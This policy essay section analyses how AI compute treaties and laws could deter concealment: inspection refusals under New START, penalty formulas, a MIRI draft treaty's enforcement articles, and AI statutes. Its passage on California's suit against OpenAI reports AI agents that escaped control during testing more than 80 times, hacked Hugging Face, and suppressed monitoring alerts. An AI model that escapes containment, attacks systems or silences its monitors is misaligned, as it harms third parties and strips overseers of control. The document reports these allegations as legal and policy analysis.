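New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. The two countries paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 the United States gave notice that it wanted to resume them, and Russia "temporarily exempted" all its facilities from inspection.

Russia relied on a clause that allowed temporary exemptions "in exceptional cases", as quoted in dfnc.ru's *Temporary Measures*. According to TASS's *FACTBOX*, it complained that Western sanctions had prevented its inspectors from working in the United States because of flight bans, visa problems and payment difficulties. Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Dispute Over New START* reports that the Biden administration replied that Russian inspectors had visas and could take commercial flights.

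In January 2023 the US State Department found that Russia had failed to comply with its duty to allow inspections. It rejected the exemption because Russia had not cited specific conditions at any specific facility. It also found that Russia had broken the treaty by failing to hold a meeting of the treaty's consultative commission on time.

The finding did not cover the warhead limit. Russia had reported 1,549 warheads in its latest declaration, one fewer than the maximum. According to the Arms Control Association, the State Department could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the limit throughout 2022, but thought Russia was probably below it at the end of the year. Air & Space Forces Magazine adds that the department did not consider any earlier excess militarily significant.

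Russia's refusal was therefore clear evidence that it had broken the inspection duty, but the United States does not seem to have treated it as strong evidence of extra warheads. That was probably right. Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START* reports that Vladimir Putin demanded an end to American support for Ukraine before treaty activities could resume. If Russia wanted to use inspections as leverage over the war, it would have refused them whether or not it was hiding anything. The factor for such a refusal in the calculation above would be close to one, not ten.

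A senior American official called both failures "easily remedied", but three weeks after the finding Putin suspended Russia's participation. Russia accused the United States of a material breach but promised to stay within the numerical limits. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and took countermeasures. It withheld its twice-yearly data in March and stopped its daily notifications in June, though in May it voluntarily published totals for its own forces.

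The inspections never resumed. The U.S. State Department (2025) still could not certify that Russia was complying at the end of 2024. The Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026) reports that the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Six months later, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that the two countries were still not discussing a replacement.

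### Should refusal itself be a breach?

One reason to make refusal a breach is that B can prove A denied access to a site without knowing what is inside, just as the IAEA's Board could condemn North Korea without knowing how much plutonium was missing. The rule should also make refusal stronger evidence of concealment. If honest states refused only 1% of the time, and states hiding chips still refused half the time, a refusal after the discrepancy would raise the chance of concealment to 90%.

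Without such a rule, a state that is hiding chips would usually do better to refuse. Let K be what A loses if inspectors find the chips, q the chance that they find them, and R what A loses by refusing. A will open the gate only if

qK < R

If inspectors find hidden chips 80% of the time, refusing an inspection has to be more than 80% as bad for A as being caught, to deter A from refusing when it has chips to hide. A regulator can fine a company that withholds information, but B has no such power over A, so the treaty would have to attach some other consequence to refusal.

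One objection to the rule is that it can harm honest states. If opening the gate would expose secrets worth S to A, even an honest A will refuse whenever S is greater than R. Raising R enough to make a dishonest state open its gate would therefore also force honest states to give up valuable secrets or break the treaty. B could exploit this by requesting access to A's most sensitive military site, knowing that A would refuse, and then citing the refusal as grounds to leave the treaty.

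Governments might also refuse to sign such a treaty, or reserve a right to keep inspectors out. The American law that implements the CWC lets the president deny an inspection that may threaten national security. A state might also complain, as Russia did about flights and visas, that a country obstructing its inspectors should not be able to condemn it for refusing inspections in return. The United States had a good answer to Russia, but in another case the complaint might be justified.

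Managed access makes the two positions easier to reconcile because it lowers S. A loses much less by cooperating if it can keep a building's purpose secret while showing that the building lacks the power to run 5,000 chips. I would therefore treat refusal as a breach only if A had no veto over the request and rejected managed access without offering a workable alternative. The inspectors should judge whether an alternative was workable, since inspectors under the CWC already have to report on access and cooperation. B should temporarily lose the right to make further requests if the Council finds that it abused the procedure.

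Such a refusal should count as a serious failure in the classification suggested earlier, not a significant omission, because A may still be honest. But neither North Korea nor Russia opened its sites after such a finding, so the treaty also needs a rule for a warehouse that stays closed to inspectors. After 14 days, for example, the parties could presume that it holds as many chips as its power supply could run. A 6-megawatt supply would then count as 5,000 undeclared H100s, well above the threshold for a significant omission. This would be harsh on an air base that used the power for radar, but A could rebut the presumption by letting inspectors trace the cables.

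## Penalties and whether they deter

A penalty deters a party only if the party expects to lose more by cheating than it would gain. Let G be the gain, p the chance of detection and F the penalty. A party that weighs nothing else will comply when

pF > G

A hypothetical company has an annual turnover of $20 billion and a 50% chance that inspectors will discover its hidden training run. A fine of 3% of turnover ($600 million) would deter the company from hiding the run if it stood to gain less than $300 million by doing so. A fine of $1 million would deter it only if the gain were less than $500,000.

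If the chance of detection fell to 10%, the 3% fine would deter only violations that gain a company less than $60 million. Better inspection and larger fines are interchangeable in this formula, but a larger fine does more harm to a company fined by mistake. False alarms also weaken deterrence, as they do between states. With a false-alarm rate of α, the condition for deterrence becomes (p − α)F > G, and a 2% rate lowers the $300 million limit to $288 million.

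The formula describes a company that calculates whether to comply. A company that never counted its chips has made no such calculation, so a fine can change its behaviour only if the prospect of being fined convinces it beforehand that counting is worth the expense.

### Penalties between states

Most of the ways B could punish A would also hurt B.

| Measure, from mildest to most severe | What A loses | What B loses |
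|---|---|---|
| Loss of votes or benefits | Influence over the treaty's bodies, or technical help | Very little |
| Suspended chip supply | Computing power it expected to buy | Sales, and eventually A's dependence on its chips |
| Sanctions | Trade and finance | Some of the same trade |
| Suspension of the agreement | B's restraint and declarations | A's restraint, and access to A's sites |
| Physical disruption | Chips, buildings and perhaps lives | Possibly a war |

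The OPCW tried the mildest of these penalties on Syria. In July 2020 its Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities behind the 2017 attacks. Syria missed the deadline, and on 21 April 2021 the member states voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's rights to vote, stand for the Council and hold office in the organisation. This was the first time the OPCW had suspended a member's rights.

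The suspension doesn't seem to have improved Syria's declaration. For more than a year afterwards, Syria refused a visa to a leading expert on the team examining the declaration. Serious cooperation began only after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad's government in December 2024. The OPCW then estimated that more than 100 undeclared sites might have been involved in the weapons programme.

Syria lost one vote among 193, which mattered little to a government accused of gassing its own citizens. A's vote would matter far more under Scher and colleagues' draft, because A could use it to veto an inspection of its own warehouse. B would lose nothing if A's vote were suspended, and the inspection might then go ahead. But the draft does not list suspension as a penalty, and A could veto it anyway. The treaty could instead bar parties from voting on complaints about themselves.

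Suspending chip supplies works only if A buys its chips from B or B's allies, and it leaves A's existing million chips running. In their notes on withdrawal, Scher and colleagues describe stronger deterrents. American and Chinese officials could install switches that let each side permanently shut off the other's clusters. New chips could require continuing approval from several parties and stop working if any of them withheld it. Or the parties could put their main data centres in third countries, which could seize them. The draft includes none of these because Scher and colleagues wanted to keep its deterrents to a minimum. Continuing approval looks the most useful because B could restore it after a false alarm, whereas a single mistake or successful hack would be disastrous with a permanent switch.

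Sanctions can hurt A badly, but they depend on other states applying them, as the disputed return of UN sanctions on Iran showed. Suspending the agreement doesn't require other states' help, but it frees A to train openly.

### What the MIRI draft permits

Under Article XI of Scher and colleagues' draft, a party (B) starts by asking another party (A) for clarification. A must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and answer it within five days. If the answer doesn't settle the matter, B can take it to the Executive Council, which may hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution.

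If the Council finds a violation, its options include:

- requiring more monitoring of the party's AI activities, or restrictions on them;
- requiring the party to give up AI hardware;
- calling for sanctions;
- recommending that other parties take "Protective Actions" under Article XII.

Confiscating the hardware seems the best penalty for hiding a cluster, because it removes both the danger and the gain. But if A sat on the Council, it could veto its own punishment. Under the majority rule in the earlier draft from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the other members could outvote A.

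Article XII lets a party act without waiting for the Council, but only if it has credible evidence that someone is developing or deploying superintelligence, or is about to, in violation of the treaty's main limits. The target can be a state or a private group, inside or outside the treaty. The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", the party should first try other measures, such as trade restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It may then sabotage the project by hacking, seize the chips, or destroy them by military action.

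The acting party must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It must limit harm to civilians where practical, and it may not use the danger as a pretext for taking territory or changing a government. The other parties promise not to treat a measured action as aggression and not to retaliate. If the Council finds misuse in its review, it can impose the penalties in Article XI.

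A cannot avoid any of this by leaving. Article XV requires 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year A must hand over its clusters or make them permanently inoperable. It would remain a possible target even after leaving.

An omission alone should not meet the test in Article XII. If A used an undeclared cluster to forecast the weather, for example, it was not trying to build superintelligence. Refusing an inspection violates Article X, but a violation of that article cannot justify Protective Actions. However, under the draft, anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is presumed to have been aiming at superintelligence. With 5,000 hidden H100s, A could reach 10^24 FLOP in 2.3 days, less than half the time it has to answer a complaint. Almost any serious case could therefore count as time-sensitive, so the requirement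 to try milder measures first might rarely apply.

### Would anyone carry out the threat?

A nuclear power has good reason to doubt that a nuclear-armed rival would bomb its data centres, because the rival would be risking its own cities over a building whose contents it might have misjudged. If the first state thinks the rival is bluffing, the threat will not deter it, and if it is wrong about the bluff, the two states may end up at war.

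The earlier condition can include this doubt. If c is the chance that B carries out its threat after discovering the violation, A complies when pcF > G. Suppose the chance of detection is 50%. If an air strike would cost A $500 billion but A thinks there is only a 1% chance that B would order one, the expected penalty is $2.5 billion. If a chip embargo would cost A $10 billion and B would impose it 80% of the time, the expected penalty is $4 billion. These invented numbers illustrate how a much milder measure can deter more.

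Scher and colleagues reply that states can take such action whether or not a treaty mentions it. They include it in the text because they regard deterrence as the core of the agreement and think deterrence works better when everyone knows the consequences. Writing the rules down also lets them limit abuse. They expect leaders who understand the danger of superintelligence to be willing to use limited force against it, and they want that option available against a government that wrongly thinks it would benefit from a recklessly built superintelligence.

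This answers part of the objection. If B's leaders believe that A's project would kill everyone, a strike is no longer an absurd risk. But if A's leaders believed the same thing, they would be unlikely to start the project. The government most likely to cheat is one that doubts the danger, and it would probably see the strike as ordinary aggression, whatever it had promised about retaliation.

The precedents cited in the draft don't settle the matter either, because none involves an attack on a nuclear-armed state. They include the 1998 bombing of Iraq, the Stuxnet cyberweapon that destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges, and the strikes on Iran in June 2025. Bombing also reduced disclosure. UN weapons inspectors left Iraq just before the 1998 attack and did not return for almost four years, and Iran has kept inspectors out of its bombed sites.

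Sabotage like Stuxnet carries less risk of war, partly because the attacker can deny it. Denial is hard to combine with the public statement the draft requires, although the attacker may delay it for security reasons. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers would deny that a training run is an armed attack, and international law does not allow force as a countermeasure.

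### Statutory fines for companies

Companies are easier to punish, because a government can fine them without risking a war. The maximum fines vary greatly among laws in force or about to take effect. The last column applies each maximum to the $20 billion company, assuming a 50% chance of detection.

| Law | Failures it covers | Maximum penalty | Gain deterred |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information; refusing a request for information or access to a model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $300 million |
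| California's SB 53 | Missing documents and incident reports; materially false statements; breaking the company's own safety framework | $1 million per violation | $500,000 |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Missing reports; false statements | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $500,000, then $1.5 million |

The European Commission has been able to impose fines under Article 101 of the EU AI Act since 2 August 2026. One duty these fines enforce closely resembles one in the treaty between A and B. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model meeting the 10^25 FLOP threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission can demand documents and test the model itself. It can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, which could cost the developer far more than the fine.

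SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. New York's deadline is 72 hours. Neither statute appears to give officials a right to test a model, so a developer would face no penalty for refusing them access.

A $1 million fine is about 26 minutes of turnover for the invented company. Fines for several violations would add up to more, and Fortune (2026) puts the possible total under SB 53 in the millions. But renting 100,000 H100s for two weeks costs about $67 million at the price assumed earlier. If the company could avoid a two-week shutdown of that many chips by hiding an incident, a $1 million fine would not deter it, even if detection were certain. The European fine would deter it in that case. But if a secret run gained the company a lead worth $2 billion, that gain would be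 more than three times the largest fine the Commission could impose.

Enforcement of SB 53 has been hard for outsiders to see. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken the law with its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI said it believed it had complied, and the attorney general's office would not tell Fortune whether it was investigating.

### California's suit against OpenAI

After the attack on Hugging Face, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September 2026 and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 1 October, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued on 16 November.

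The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI's testing was a public nuisance and that the company violated the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

The complaint also alleges failures of disclosure. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, but in the weeks before the attack ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped. This accusation of misleading the public directly supports the first claim.

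The complaint also alleges that OpenAI withheld from investigators details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). The company allegedly answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. But neither of the complaint's legal claims seems to seek a penalty for the incomplete answers. The caption doesn't cite SB 53 either, although a violation of another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

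OpenAI denies that it has been secretive. Its spokesperson told the press that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem, including detailed technical and independent reports (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He also said that every major laboratory had identified the same problem and that California was singling OpenAI out. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

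California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each against each of the two named OpenAI companies, the penalty would be $400,000. Courts can count many more violations when a company has misled many people. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson, based on the number of deceptive marketing communications about its pelvic mesh. To reach the $600 million in the European example, a court would have to find 240,000 violations by a single defendant.

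The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. That alone is a weak deterrent, because a company that loses its gain only when it is caught still profits from misconduct on average. To remove that expected profit, the state would have to add a penalty of at least G(1 − p)/p, where G is the gain and p is the probability of detection. With a 50% chance of detection, the added penalty would have to be at least as large as the gain.

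Court orders may deter more than either payment, because losing a few months would probably hurt a company competing with other developers more than losing a few million dollars. Florida sued OpenAI in June over ChatGPT, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). Its attorney general later asked for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without outside oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*.

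A state willing to sue an AI laboratory might still hesitate to ask a court to shut it down if the industry supports the state's budget. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, but AI companies brought the state $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). That money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus.

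### Broken pledges and the FTC

The Federal Trade Commission could use a similar theory against a company that broke its promises under the White House Accord. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive business practices. Under the agency's 1983 policy statement, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers and concerns something that matters to their decisions. The agency has often applied this standard to companies that broke promises in their privacy policies.

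The pledge doesn't have to be a contract. If a laboratory told customers that an independent auditor had checked its safeguards when it had not hired one, the FTC would have a fairly simple case. A vague promise to make models safer would be much harder to use. So would a sincere promise that the laboratory later failed to keep, unless it went on telling customers that it was keeping the promise. The laboratory could also argue that nobody had chosen its chatbot because of the Accord.

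The main weakness is that the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. In 2021 the Supreme Court also took away the agency's usual way of recovering money through the courts. The agency typically obtains an order forbidding further deception, and violating that order can be very expensive. Facebook agreed to such an order in 2011 to settle charges over its privacy promises. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the order, about 9% of the previous year's revenue.

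This two-stage approach suits a company that will be making privacy promises for decades, but it deters less if one hidden training run could decide the race. Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that the FTC was already investigating OpenAI and other developers in the autumn of 2026, but no order against a laboratory for breaking the Accord seems to have followed. Even a successful case would protect American customers, and China could not bring one.

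### Penalties written into a contract

Laboratories that made a lawful pacing agreement would not have to rely on regulators. They could set their own penalties.

**Agreed damages.** The contract can name the sum that a laboratory owes for each hidden run, so that nobody has to prove what a lost lead was worth. But American courts generally enforce an agreed sum only if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss, and they reject one that is meant to punish. That conflicts with the deterrence condition. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the sum has to be more than twice the gain, which may be well above any one victim's loss. English courts have been more flexible since 2015, asking whether the sum is out of all proportion to the injured party's legitimate interest in performance.

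Deposits solve the problem of collecting the money. Each laboratory could place $600 million with a bank, which would release it to the others once a named expert confirmed a violation. At 5% interest, tying up the money would cost each laboratory $30 million a year, less any interest the deposit earned. A smaller laboratory might not be able to afford that, so deposits should probably be a share of turnover. Courts may still treat a forfeited deposit as a penalty.

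Loss of access could be the most effective penalty for a laboratory that rents its computing power. Its cloud provider could agree to suspend service after a finding of concealment, which would affect the laboratory the same day. Suspension would have little effect on a laboratory with its own data centres. The provider would also lose a large customer, so the contract should require it to suspend service rather than leave the decision to the provider.

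A fine on a company may not deter an executive from hiding chips. American securities law deals with this by making chief executives personally certify financial reports. One who wilfully certifies a false report can face up to 20 years in prison. A statute could impose the same duty on whoever signs a chip register.

### Why concealment should cost more than a reported error

The classification suggested earlier is more lenient towards a party that reports its own omission, and the same reasoning applies to fines on companies. Let r be the penalty for a reported error, g what the company gives up by coming clean, q the chance that somebody finds out otherwise, and F the penalty for concealment. The company will report if

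r + g < qF

If the penalties for reporting and concealment are equal, silence is always cheaper, because the chance of discovery, q, is less than one. With a 50% chance of discovery, a $600 million penalty for concealment and $100 million at stake in the undeclared work, the company will report only if the penalty for reporting is less than $200 million. Leniency for honest reports works only if the expected penalty for concealment exceeds the value of the work the company would give up. If penalties were capped at $1 million, silence would cost $500,000 on average, so even a complete amnesty would not persuade the company to give up $100 million.

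Concealment also makes detection less likely. If deleting logs cuts the chance of discovery from 50% to 25%, the penalty has to double to deter the same gain. If a missing entry already carried the maximum penalty, a company that had left out a cluster would face no further penalty for forging the delivery papers.

Current laws only partly make this distinction. The Commission can fine only intentional or negligent failures, and it must consider their gravity and duration. SB 53 excuses a false statement that was reasonable and made in good faith. But both laws set a single maximum penalty for all these failures, and SB 53's is so low that it leaves little room to penalize a lie more heavily than a late report.

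The suit against OpenAI also shows how a developer's disclosures can be used against it. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", a figure that came from OpenAI. He also cited the company's October report that its agents had suppressed monitoring alerts. He could hardly have ignored either, and people harmed by an incident should not lose their claims because the developer reported it. But another laboratory's lawyers might read the complaint and advise their engineers to write less down.

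American aviation offers a possible compromise. The aviation regulator normally won't penalize a pilot who breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days to a system run by NASA. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. A similar rule for chip registers could waive the fine for a company that promptly reports an honest mistake. The waiver should probably not be available every time, since a company that could always correct its register without a fine would have little reason to count its chips properly the first time.
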